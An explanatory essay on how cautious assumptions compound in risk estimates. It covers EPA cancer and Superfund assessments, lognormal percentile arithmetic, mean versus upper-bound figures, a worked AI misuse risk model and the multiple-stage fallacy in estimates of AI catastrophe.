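# Compounding conservatism and the pressure to overstate catastrophic risk

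## What a conservative risk estimate is

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is, or how much of it to expect, such as the extra cancers per 100,000 people who live near a factory or the yearly chance that a reactor core melts. The people who calculate these numbers rarely know every quantity they need. Where they are unsure, many deliberately choose a value that, if wrong, is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. Engineers and toxicologists call such a value conservative. US regulators made the practice routine in cancer assessment, and versions of it are used in nuclear safety, pandemic planning and now the assessment of AI systems.

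Critics of conservative risk estimates make two claims. The first is that caution at each step of a calculation accumulates until the final figure lies far above what the evidence supports, which is usually called compounding conservatism. The second is that regulators, campaigners, AI companies and safety organisations tend to produce high numbers because they gain from them. Either claim could be true without the other. Both matter more when a number triggers action, as it would under some proposals for governing advanced AI. These proposals state a risk threshold (a level of risk or capability at which a rule requires action) as a numerical probability of catastrophe. A cautious upper estimate can exceed such a threshold when an average would not. An estimate can also stay below the threshold because it omits a whole route to disaster, so people who answer the critics worry about numbers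 that are too low.

### From emissions to cancer cases

Cancer regulation is the clearest example of how assessors build a risk estimate. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article, Nichols and Zeckhauser of Harvard's Kennedy School summarized the method used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in three steps. They disliked the method, but the agency's guidelines from the same year confirm their description on the main points.

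Assessors first estimate how much of a substance gets into the environment. They then estimate exposure, or how much of it reaches people, using population data, assumptions about how people behave and a computer model of how the substance spreads. Finally, they read the harm per unit of exposure from a dose-response function, a curve that relates the amount a person takes in to the chance of cancer. They multiply the three to get the risk estimate.

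In an invented example, a plant emits 100 tonnes of a solvent a year, and a model predicts that each tonne adds 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre to the air of the nearest town. Residents therefore breathe an extra 1 microgram per cubic metre. If breathing that much over a lifetime raises each resident's chance of cancer by 1 in 100,000, a town of 50,000 people should expect half an extra case over a lifetime. The same method applies to accidents, with the yearly frequency of the event in place of emissions. The assessor then estimates how many people the event would reach and what it would do to them.

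Each step of a risk estimate leaves room for caution. EPA often assumed that plants run at full capacity, though few do, and it assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years when their average economic life was less than a third of that. For "maximum individual risk", its assessors imagined a person who spends an entire life outdoors at the point of highest pollution.

The dose-response step is the hardest. The risks that worry regulators are usually 1 in 10,000 or less over a lifetime, too small to detect even in very large populations, so scientists study laboratory animals given enormous doses, or heavily exposed workers, and extrapolate to lower doses. EPA's default was a straight line at low doses, which means that half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is entirely safe. Under most alternative curves, risk falls faster as the dose drops. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser,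 the simplest straight-line model often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives did, and no experiment could settle which curve was right. EPA also used the steepest slope that the data could not reject at the 95% confidence level instead of the best-fitting one, which in most cases raised the estimate by a factor of two or three. The 95% confidence level covers only the statistical fit, not the chance that the straight line itself is wrong.

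### Mean, median and upper bound

Disputes over these estimates often involve three summary figures. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the possible values of a risk, each weighted by its probability. The median is the value that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. An upper bound is a figure the true risk is believed unlikely to exceed, often the 95th percentile of the uncertainty distribution.

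Nichols and Zeckhauser gave an example small enough to do by hand. Scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times worse. The mean is

0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (10 in 100,000) = 1.9 in 100,000,

or about 2 in 100,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, which is also the single most likely value. The 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000. So the same evidence, honestly handled, yields figures that differ by a factor of ten, and the upper bound is about five times the mean. If a rule demanded controls above 5 in 100,000, this chemical would be well over the line by its upper bound and well under it by its mean.

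The mean includes the one-in-ten chance that the risk is much higher. The most likely value leaves it out, so it is less neutral than it may look. Across a hundred chemicals with this same uncertainty, about ninety would have the low figure and ten the high one, so the average would be 1.9 in 100,000. A regulator who planned around the most likely value would expect roughly half the cancers that occurred.

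For the rare and enormous harms that this debate now concerns, a 95th-percentile estimate can even be lower than the mean. EPA (2004), a staff paper from the agency's Risk Assessment Task Force that did not set agency policy, gives a hypothetical example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1, while the mean is about 19.5 (misprinted in the paper as 1.947). A hazard that will probably cause no harm but has a 1% chance of causing enormous harm has the same kind of distribution, so a 95th-percentile estimate of it would be less cautious than the mean.

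The 90 and the 10 often come from nothing firmer than expert judgement. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) acknowledged that there was not yet an established procedure for making a "best" estimate between the upper limit and a lower limit that might be zero. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted decisions to rest on the mean, but they called that a long-range goal because at several steps the only option was to ask a number of experts for subjective probabilities. The structured form of this procedure is now called expert elicitation. Much of the appeal of an upper bound is that the assessor doesn't have to put a probability on each model.

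### Who decides how cautious to be

Risk assessment means estimating how large a risk is. Risk management means deciding what to do about it, taking costs, law and politics into account. In 1983 the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, urged federal agencies to keep the scientific work separate from the policy work. EPA stated in its 1986 guidelines that assessors would estimate risks without considering the consequences of regulating.

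Suppose one reading programme works better for poor pupils and another works better for average ones, and a government cares more about the poor pupils. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that nobody would express this preference by exaggerating the first programme's test results. The government would give those gains more weight when it chose between the programmes. Similarly, a society that dreads cancer more than car crashes can spend more to prevent a cancer death without distorting its estimate of the cancer risk.

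So why put caution into the number at all? Agencies have given several reasons, and some are better than others.

The most familiar reason to make a conservative estimate is that too lax a standard can injure people, while too strict a standard wastes money. Decision theorists speak of asymmetric loss when an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other, and regulators described their response to it as "err on the side of safety". In 2004, EPA staff described the policy as requiring that assessments "should not knowingly underestimate or grossly overestimate risks". This rules out any knowing underestimate but only gross overestimates.

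Statutes also favor conservative estimates, though less uniformly than agencies sometimes imply. Part of the Clean Air Act calls for "an ample margin of safety", and pesticide law adds a tenfold margin for infants and children. But the Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to publish the expected or central estimate of risk along with the appropriate upper and lower bounds.

Another reason for conservative assumptions was that the mechanism of most cancers was unknown. EPA argued in 1986 that a chemical that speeds up the process behind ordinary background cancer should act almost linearly at low doses, and that humans might be as sensitive as the most sensitive animal tested. Both assumptions have some basis.

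High-end assumptions also let an agency screen risks with little effort. If a risk looks trivial even when every input is pessimistic, the agency can drop it and focus on others. This is probably the least controversial use of conservatism, as long as nobody later quotes the screening figure as a finding.

The argument against conservative estimates is that they can lead people to choose the worse option. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, chemical A carries a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, while chemical B is 95% likely to be harmless and 5% likely to carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's worst case is ten times A's risk, but its mean risk is 1 in 20,000, so a person who chooses A out of caution doubles their chance of getting cancer. Among a million people, A would cause about 100 cancers a year, while B would probably cause none but might cause 1,000. Some people therefore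 object that a society should avoid the large disaster even at a higher average toll. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very sceptical of this objection, and thought it hardly applied to environmental carcinogens, whose victims are few and scattered. The objection is stronger for a catastrophe from which a society could not recover. Even there, their other reply still holds, that dread of a large disaster is a reason to act on a small probability but does not justify overstating it.

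Richard Belzer, a staff economist at the White House budget office, argued in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991) that the size of a safety margin is a value judgement that belongs to accountable officials, and objected to concealing it inside an ostensibly scientific estimate. EPA staff answered in 2004 that assessing risk and making decisions were "not necessarily separate" at their agency, since decision-makers usually request the assessments. They added that the agency sets its policy positions outside any particular assessment and must state them openly. They also acknowledged that actual assessments did not always present the range of risk as explicitly as the policy required.

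EPA replaced the 1986 guidelines in 2005, but conservative assumptions are still disputed. An executive order of May 2025 limits reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" to cases where the law requires them, according to a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. That December, EPA proposed to stop using the cancer estimate for formaldehyde from its own toxicity programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026), written for a law firm that defends companies, notes that the agency cited the order among its grounds and kept its finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk. In spring 2026, the agency's deputy administrator told its offices to review their past use of IRIS assessments, of which there are more than 500. According to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026),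 his memo repeated the industry complaint that IRIS scientists are far too conservative, and he had earlier worked as a lawyer for companies accused of toxic pollution. EPA replied that he had met his ethics obligations and that the directive would not put people at risk.

### When a high number is an exaggeration

People on both sides of this quarrel tend to run together three things that call for different remedies.

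A labelled upper bound is a high estimate presented as one. EPA took this approach in its 1986 guidelines, at least on paper. The agency described its figure as a plausible upper limit, warned that it was not necessarily a realistic prediction and that the true risk "may be as low as zero", and told its staff never to present the number alone. Such a bound may be a poor basis for policy, but it isn't an inflated estimate, if that term means a figure higher than its label indicates.

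Readers can mistake an upper bound for a best estimate when its label is dropped, though the assessor may have done nothing wrong. "No more than 1 in 10,000, and perhaps zero" in a technical appendix can become "1 in 10,000" in a press release. In the 90/10 example, this leaves the reader believing in a risk five times the mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought most policy makers knew that cancer figures were upper bounds. But those officials rarely received the range or the most likely value, and few realised how many choices had pushed the figures upward. A similar problem arises in climate policy. In its May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, the Trump administration criticised the use of RCP 8.5, a worst-case emissions scenario that assumes more coal burning by the end of the century than estimates of recoverable reserves would allow. The complaint was about presenting the scenario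 as a likely outcome. It could still be useful if clearly labelled as a worst case.

The charge of bad faith is different. It claims that an assessor chose an input because it would raise the estimate and help win an argument. Belzer hinted at this in the case of cadmium, a toxic metal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates US workplaces, had based a proposed exposure limit on an animal test rather than a high-quality human study. It said that the animal test controlled exposure better and could predict tumours at several sites in the body. The animal data also implied a risk ten times higher, and Belzer asked whether that had influenced the choice. He offered no direct evidence that it had, and a sincere policy of caution would have led the agency to the same data.

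A reader therefore can't tell from a high number alone why it is high. To show intent, a critic needs documents or a pattern, such as analysts changing methods whenever the change raises the result. The same is true of low numbers. In 2003 the White House budget office collected public comments on federal risk assessment. According to a summary by EPA staff, most were complaints that the EPA overstated risks. Others were complaints that it understated them, because it assessed chemicals one at a time while people breathe and drink many of them together.

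## How cautious assumptions multiply

Most risk estimates are products, so exaggerations in their factors multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser gave a simple example in which a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each one at twice its mean. The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times the mean risk. Few assessors would defend overstating a risk 32-fold in one step, even though they could defend each doubling.

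EPA's work on benzene, which causes cancer, shows how such a chain can build up. In the late 1970s the agency gave priority to plants that made maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, on the strength of emission figures about five times higher than its final ones. It modelled the plants with weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions that keep pollution near the ground are common, and an industry critique put the resulting overstatement at more than 50% on average. Two of EPA's own analysts thought that its estimate of benzene's potency was four times too high. If all three complaints were right, the early estimate was about 5 × 1.5 × 4 = 30 times too high, although no single step was out by more than a factor of five. (One of the three came from an interested party, and the potency dispute turned on which workers to count and how much benzene they had breathed.)

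The range can be much wider when scientists disagree about the model itself. Decision analysts who studied perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, allowed only two options at each of three steps: rat or mouse data, conversion to human doses by weight or by surface area, and a curved or straight dose-response line. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could say which combination of options was best, and EPA's usual procedure would have picked the one with the highest estimate.

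### The percentile of a stacked estimate

A multiple such as 32 measures how far an estimate lies above the mean, but not how likely the true risk is to be higher still. To calculate that probability, the assessor needs a probability distribution for each factor. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) considers the case where every factor is lognormal. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell curve, so it is as likely to exceed ten times its median as to fall below a tenth of it. Analysts often use this distribution for quantities they know only to within some multiple.

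We can write each factor as its median multiplied by e^(σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and σ measures the factor's uncertainty. The 95th percentile of Z is 1.645, so the factor's 95th percentile is its median multiplied by e^(1.645σ). Multiplying n such factors adds their logarithms. If the factors are independent and equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n rather than σn, because high draws on some factors partly cancel low draws on others.

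An assessor who multiplies n 95th percentiles together, which will be called stacking here, lands 1.645σn above the median on the logarithmic scale. Dividing by σ√n gives the position in standard deviations, and σ cancels:

percentile of the stacked estimate = Φ(1.645√n),

where Φ is the share of the bell curve that lies below a given point. It makes no difference whether the factors are uncertain by a factor of two or a thousand, as long as they are all equally so.

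| Number of factors | Percentile of the stacked estimate | Chance that the true risk is higher | Chance according to the shortcut 0.05^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 99.95 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 5 | 99.988 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Bogen calls this drift "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainty, and the percentile the assessor chooses for each. Using medians causes no drift when the inputs are lognormal, because the product of their medians is the median of their product. With four such inputs of equal uncertainty, setting each just below its 80th percentile puts the product at its 95th.

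The effect is weaker when some factors are more uncertain than others. In general, the position is 1.645 times the sum of the σs, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one factor has a σ ten times as large as each of the other three, the stacked estimate lies at about the 98.2nd percentile instead of the 99.95th, because caution about the three minor factors adds little. Counting the cautious assumptions in a risk assessment is therefore a poor way to judge how cautious the result is.

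The last column of the table uses a shortcut that some critics of EPA used in the 1980s. They reasoned that because each 95th percentile has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that the product is too low must be 0.05 to the nth power. Adam Finkel, then a research fellow at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that this bordered on "sleight-of-hand". He pointed out that the shortcut counts only the cases in which every input is too low at once, but a product can also be too low because one input is far too low. For example, if two factors are each set at five times their median, the stacked estimate is 25 times the median. If the first quantity turns out to be 12 times its median and the second 2.5 times, the product is 30 times the median. The stacked estimate is then too low, even though the second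 input was set at twice its true value.

Finkel calculated that three stacked lognormal factors reach the 99.8th percentile, but he compared this with the shortcut's figure for five factors, the 99.99996th. His objection still holds when the number of factors is the same, and it gets stronger as the chain gets longer. The shortcut understates the chance of an underestimate about 17-fold for three factors and nearly 400-fold for five. But the correct percentiles are extreme too. The true risk would exceed a five-factor stacked estimate labelled "95th percentile" about once in 8,500 cases, although the label implies once in 20.

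Assessors can avoid stacking cautious assumptions by carrying the whole range of each uncertain input through to the result, a method known as probabilistic risk assessment. In the usual version, Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The assessor then takes the mean or the 95th percentile of the results.

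Replacing single values with plausible ranges doesn't always lower the estimate. In 1987 EPA reduced its figure for the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. The agency had adopted an industry model of how mice and humans process the chemical and used a single best estimate for each of the model's 46 biological parameters, which left out the uncertainty in those values. According to Finkel, two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times with plausible ranges for the parameters. The 95th percentile of their results was higher than EPA's original figure and more than ten times the revised one.

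### A worked example with four factors

The same arithmetic now applies to AI risk assessment. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate misuse risk from the number of people or groups who attempt a type of attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. They combine these factors by simulation rather than by stacking cautious values.

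Suppose the median estimates are 20 attackers, five attempts each a year, a 1% chance of success per attempt and $1 million of damage per success. If the four quantities are independent and lognormal, the median yearly damage is 20 × 5 × 0.01 × $1 million = $1 million. Suppose also that each quantity's 95th percentile is five times its median. An assessor who uses the 95th percentile for all four assumes 100 attackers, 25 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success, which gives $625 million a year.

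The real 95th percentile of the product is $25 million. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √4 = 2 times that of a single factor's, so the 95th percentile is 5² times the median, not 5⁴ times. The mean is higher than the median because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. It equals the median multiplied by e raised to half the variance of the logarithm, a factor of about 6.8 here, so the mean is about $6.8 million. The stacked estimate is presented as a 95th percentile, but it is 25 times the real one and about 92 times the mean.

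Now suppose that experts know much less, and each 95th percentile is 100 times its median.

| Yearly damage | Each 95th percentile is 5 times its median | Each 95th percentile is 100 times its median |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1 million | $1 million |
| True 95th percentile | $25 million | $10 billion |
| Mean | $6.8 million | $6.4 trillion |
| Stacked 95th percentiles | $625 million | $100 trillion |

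With the wider spread, the mean is 640 times the true 95th percentile. The mean also exceeds the 95th percentile in EPA's soil-sample example. A regulator who approved any system whose 95th percentile was below $20 billion would approve this one, even though its average damage would be far above that limit. With four equal factors, the mean exceeds the true 95th percentile once each factor's 95th percentile is more than about 15 times its median. That much uncertainty is not unusual. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that alternative estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by factors of 100 or more.

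The $6.4 trillion mean needs some correction, because a success probability can't exceed 1. This hardly matters in the narrow case, where the lognormal curve puts only about one chance in 800,000 above that limit, but in the wide case it puts 5% there. A lognormal curve also allows yearly damage greater than all the wealth in the world, and much of the $6.4 trillion comes from such outcomes. If the analyst caps success at 1 and yearly damage at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the mean falls to under $90 billion and the 95th percentile to about $8 billion. The mean is still about ten times the upper bound, but it now depends heavily on where the analyst sets the damage cap, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

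Murray and colleagues use bounded distributions, which cannot produce a success rate above 1. They acknowledge that their ranges describe experts' uncertainty about average values, not the full spread of possible outcomes, so their total is probably too low when damage has a long tail. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

Even in the wide case, stacking overstates the mean about 16-fold. For lognormal factors, however many there are, it stops overstating the mean only when each factor's 95th percentile is more than about 220 times its median. Finkel made a similar calculation for three factors, but his "factor of 100" corresponds to two standard deviations instead of the 95th percentile. On his assumptions, the stacked 95th percentiles are far above the mean, but the mean is about four times the true 95th percentile of the product. Three stacked 90th percentiles give only about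 2.5 times the mean, which he described as barely conservative.

### Correlated errors and missing pathways

The errors in the factors are often not independent, although everything so far assumes they are. In Finkel's example, an assessor who overlooks an indirect route by which a chemical reaches people will underestimate both the average concentration that people encounter and the number of people exposed.

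Errors that rise and fall together don't cancel, so the true upper bound moves towards the stacked one. In the narrow version of the misuse example, suppose the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5. The true 95th percentile rises from $25 million to about $162 million, and the mean rises from $6.8 million to about $120 million. The stacked estimate stays at $625 million, so it is now about 5 times the mean instead of 92 times. At perfect correlation, the stacked estimate equals the true 95th percentile, and the mean is higher, at about $2.1 billion.

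AI misuse could plausibly produce this kind of correlation, because a model that makes attacks more likely to succeed would probably attract more attackers and lead each to try more often. Murray and colleagues expect more actors to make attempts as the chance of success rises, but they left this link out of their calculation to keep it manageable. Factors can also be negatively correlated. If successful attacks lead targets to improve their defences, high values of one factor tend to occur with low values of another, and stacking cautious values overstates the total by even more than the formula for independent factors implies.

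An analyst can vary the assumption of independence, but a route to harm that nobody has modelled is harder to deal with, because the calculation gives it a probability of zero. Finkel listed several routes that cancer assessors had tended to omit. People whose tap water contains a volatile carcinogen may inhale more of it in the shower than they swallow. People near a source of dioxin may take in more of it through vegetables and milk than through the air. Assessors also treated all humans as equally susceptible, although a preliminary study by Finkel had found it plausible that 5% of people are about 25 times more susceptible than the average person. He calculated that, with that much variation, an otherwise neutral procedure would understate the average risk by more than a factor of seven.

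Finkel argued that conservative assumptions in the steps an assessor models may make up for the steps left out, as an engineer's safety margin protects against failures nobody has thought of. Removing the caution without adding the missing steps could then make the overall risk estimate less accurate. He conceded that hedging against unknown factors can become circular, and he found it intellectually unsatisfying to rely on errors offsetting each other.

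Another weakness in the argument is that the amount of caution is unrelated to the size of the omitted risk. In the misuse example, the stacked figure would cover an omitted route with a mean about 90 times that of the modelled one, but that margin comes entirely from experts' uncertainty about four unrelated quantities. If they had been more certain, the margin would have shrunk while the omitted risk stayed the same. A separate allowance for unmodelled routes would at least be visible, and statisticians have a standard way to include one, called a "leak" term. Murray and colleagues acknowledged its importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

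### Reversed rankings

If all estimates were too high by the same factor, officials could still use them to decide which risk to tackle first. Nichols and Zeckhauser object that the factor varies. Suppose substance A has a true risk of 2 and substance B a true risk of 1, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. The estimates are then 4 for A and 10 for B, so an agency would control B more strictly and might drive users to A, its more dangerous substitute. Nichols and Zeckhauser call this error the "chemical A mistake", after their example of a person who chooses the more dangerous chemical out of caution.

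The amount of overstatement varies for reasons unrelated to the actual danger. When an agency always uses the most sensitive species, testing another species can raise the risk estimate but never lower it. Finkel noted that this gives an industrial company little reason to pay for another animal test. Assessors also have more room for pessimistic assumptions when a risk is less certain, which favours familiar products over new ones, whose patterns of use they have to guess.

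EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in petrol shows how uneven caution could have affected a choice between risks. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by drawing a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to city air with a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted heart deaths only among white men aged 40 to 59, because the study linking lead to blood pressure had a significant result only for men and its best data came from that group. Even so, it estimated that the rule might prevent 5,000 cardiovascular deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations. The gap was so wide that the difference in caution did not decide the outcome, but with closer estimates it could have led to the wrong decision.

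Finkel accepted this criticism and called it one of two "very potent" arguments against conservatism (the other was the lost incentive for research). He pointed out that a regulator may unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with another that has a 1 in 10 chance. But he argued that central estimates don't solve the problem, because they still often rank risks in the wrong order. If two lognormal risks have medians that differ by a factor of two, and each has a 95th percentile five times its median, there is a 31% chance that the one with the lower median is really the larger. He wanted analysts to estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of the two risks, so that officials could see how likely their ranking was to be wrong.

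### When caution enters twice

A cautious estimate is often judged against a rule that is itself cautious. Suppose a government decides society can tolerate an average loss of $70 million a year from some misuse of AI, and sets the legal limit at $7 million to leave a tenfold margin for error. A system with the narrow distributions above has a mean loss of $6.8 million and just passes. If its developer submits the stacked estimate of $625 million, the system fails because the estimate is almost 90 times the limit. Nobody chose the total margin, which is now 10 × 92, or about 920.

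People can make this mistake in good faith. Those who set a limit may not know that the estimate already includes a margin, and those who make the estimate may not know that the limit includes one too. Finkel thought regulators did occasionally mistake an upper limit for a central estimate and inflate it again, but he blamed poor education rather than upper limits themselves. Nichols and Zeckhauser worried that officials who learn the numbers are always high may instead start to discount them by guesswork and rely more on what industry can afford or what is politically convenient.

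A rule can prevent the double margin by stating which figure it limits, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. Either can work, but the two limits will differ numerically even when they express the same tolerance for risk. Murray and colleagues want assessments to support claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which specifies both the percentile and the amount. A margin may still be useful to account for omitted routes to harm, but assessors should apply it only once and explain why.

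### Deciding on the mean

Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed basing decisions on the mean, and they used home insurance to argue that this leaves people free to be cautious. Many owners would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100, and they don't need to believe that the house will burn down to do so.

Finkel objected to averaging competing theories. The average depends on the weights that experts give each theory, and he could hardly imagine a method more open to disguised policy choices. It may also describe something impossible, such as a chemical with "half a threshold" when one theory holds that the chemical has a safe threshold and another that it has none. He compared the average to half a loaf of bread, which is not the same as an even chance of a whole one. And if officials respond to ambiguity by lowering their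 estimate, companies have a reason to keep producing rival theories. In the late 1980s EPA proposed to cut its potency estimate for dioxin 17-fold, and at first defended the new figure as near the midpoint of the range between two incompatible models' estimates.

For one person facing one chemical, a 50% chance of a 2 in 100,000 risk and a 50% chance of no risk do amount to a risk of 1 in 100,000, whether or not any real chemical has that potency. The analogy with bread works better for a whole population, where it becomes the familiar objection to risking a large disaster.

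Finkel was right that no summary figure is neutral. He observed that reporting the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as nineteen times as bad as an overestimate, while reporting the median treats the two as equally bad. The mean suits people who think larger errors are worse, though he allowed that even the mean might be too low if underestimates were especially harmful. He wanted to show decision-makers the whole distribution and let them choose how cautious to be.

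In the worked example, the mean is stable when uncertainty is narrow, and it is plainly a better guide than a stacked bound. When uncertainty is wide, the mean depends on outcomes so unlikely that no data constrain them, and two honest analysts can differ by a factor of 70 over where to cap the damage. Most catastrophic risks have this wide uncertainty. The mean is still the right quantity to use if the goal is to reduce expected harm, but publishing it alone would give officials false confidence. They would also need to see how much of it comes from the worst 1% of outcomes.

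### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplication can also push an estimate down. If an analyst splits a scenario into many steps that must all happen and assigns each a probability that is a little too low, the errors compound the way cautious assumptions do. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the scenario has a 53% chance, but an analyst who puts each step at 70% gets 12%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, quoted in jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), people forget that each probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened. Even when they remember, they don't revise their view of the world as much as they would if they had watched those surprising steps occur. They also overlook other routes to the same result. Finally, they tend to give middling probabilities to anything uncertain, so a sceptic can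 drive the total towards zero by listing more steps.

Yudkowsky's main example was Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. In August 2015 Silver described "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts, and he put Trump's chance of winning it at 2%. Six stages at an even chance each would give 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived three of them has shown that the forecaster misjudged his support, so his chances at the fourth should rise sharply. If his chances at the successive stages were 50%, 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, his overall chance would be 19%. One upset can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, since such events should happen one time in fifty, but Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes Silver as saying, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake."

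Estimates of AI catastrophe have drawn the same complaint. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of a series of premises and concluded that there was at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the chance was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He argued partly that a catastrophe could happen in many ways, whereas Carlsmith had treated it as requiring every step in a chain.

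One argument for the method is that the multiplication rule is a theorem. If ten things must all happen, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 35%. Anyone who thinks the total is higher has to say which step is more certain than that, or name another route. People often overestimate instead, finding a detailed story more convincing than a bare one, although added detail cannot make it more likely. Yudkowsky had also criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that a frozen human body could one day be revived. Jefftk replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, could see only one plausible route, and had hoped for a high answer. He accepted that it is hard to imagine vividly enough that the earlier steps have already happened. His best evidence for the method was that companies routinely estimate how many visitors will become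 customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and do much better than by guessing the total.

That example has a limit, because a company can measure each of its rates, while nobody can measure the steps to a catastrophe that has never happened. Murray and colleagues describe the trade-off in splitting AI risks into smaller steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a list of sub-steps may leave out routes that an expert might allow for when judging the whole stage, and if experts picture different mechanisms for each sub-step, their combined estimates may not match any coherent scenario. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

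Adding alternative routes to a catastrophe can inflate its estimated probability, just as adding required steps can shrink it. When the routes are independent and any one is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of the chances that each fails. Three routes with a 10% chance each give 27%, so an analyst who models only one understates the risk by almost two-thirds. Twenty routes at 5% each give 64%, so someone who wants a frightening number can keep adding routes with probabilities too small for anyone to bother disputing.

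## Chemical risk estimates checked against averages and measured harm

The best test of a cancer estimate would be to count the cancers, but for most regulated chemicals nobody can. In the 1980s, EPA applied its usual cautious assumptions to several dozen toxic substances in the air and estimated that they caused fewer than 2,000 cancers a year in total. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that Americans were contracting about 850,000 cancers a year, so the estimate was less than a quarter of 1% of cases. Nobody could tell from national statistics whether the true number was 2,000 or 70.

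Researchers have therefore mostly compared official risk estimates with other calculations, which use either average inputs or a different model. A smaller group of studies compares the estimates with observed cases of illness, usually in laboratory animals or heavily exposed workers.

### Superfund sites recalculated with average values

The clearest measurements of overstatement come from Superfund, the programme Congress created in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites. Contractors using EPA's methods estimate the cancer risk a site would pose if nobody cleaned it up. For polluted drinking water, they multiply a chemical's concentration by how much water a person drinks and for how long. They divide the result by body weight and a 70-year lifetime to get an average daily dose, then multiply that dose by the chemical's cancer potency. EPA generally requires a clean-up if the lifetime risk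 is above 1 in 10,000. Between that level and 1 in a million, officials have discretion.

Around 1990, the EPA's standard assumptions were that an adult drank 2 litres of tap water a day and lived at one address for 30 years. Average consumption was about 1.4 litres, and the median stay was about nine years. Those two assumptions raise the risk estimate nearly fivefold. If the assessor also set the concentration at six times its average, the estimate would be almost 30 times higher than one based on typical values.

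Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that EPA's guidance told assessors to combine so many high-end inputs that the resulting clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency intended. EPA's target was that no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed at a cleaned-up site should face a risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris were both consultants, and the firm of one, Environ, had written the 1987 proposal that Finkel cited for the mistaken 0.05-to-the-nth shortcut, but their argument also holds with the correct arithmetic.

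*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) recalculated EPA's risk estimates for 141 sites, using means instead of EPA's cautious values for contaminant concentration, exposure duration and ingestion rate. EPA's estimates were 27 times higher than the recalculated ones. Three inputs that are each three times too high would produce this factor, although the three may not have contributed equally. With mean values, over 40% of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where clean-up is discretionary. The rest, somewhat under 60%, would still have required one, so at most of these sites the extra caution did not change whether EPA had to act.

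The factor of 27 could be too low or too high. The recalculation left EPA's potency estimates alone, and the three researchers noted that adjusting other cautious inputs might widen the gap. But the mean-based figure also omits any exposure route that EPA omitted. Using the average length of stay also changes what is being estimated. People who move away after nine years reduce their own risk, but others move in and drink the same water, so if risk is proportional to dose, the number of cancers in the town hardly changes. Finkel noted that a consultant who criticised the long-stay assumption had conceded this.

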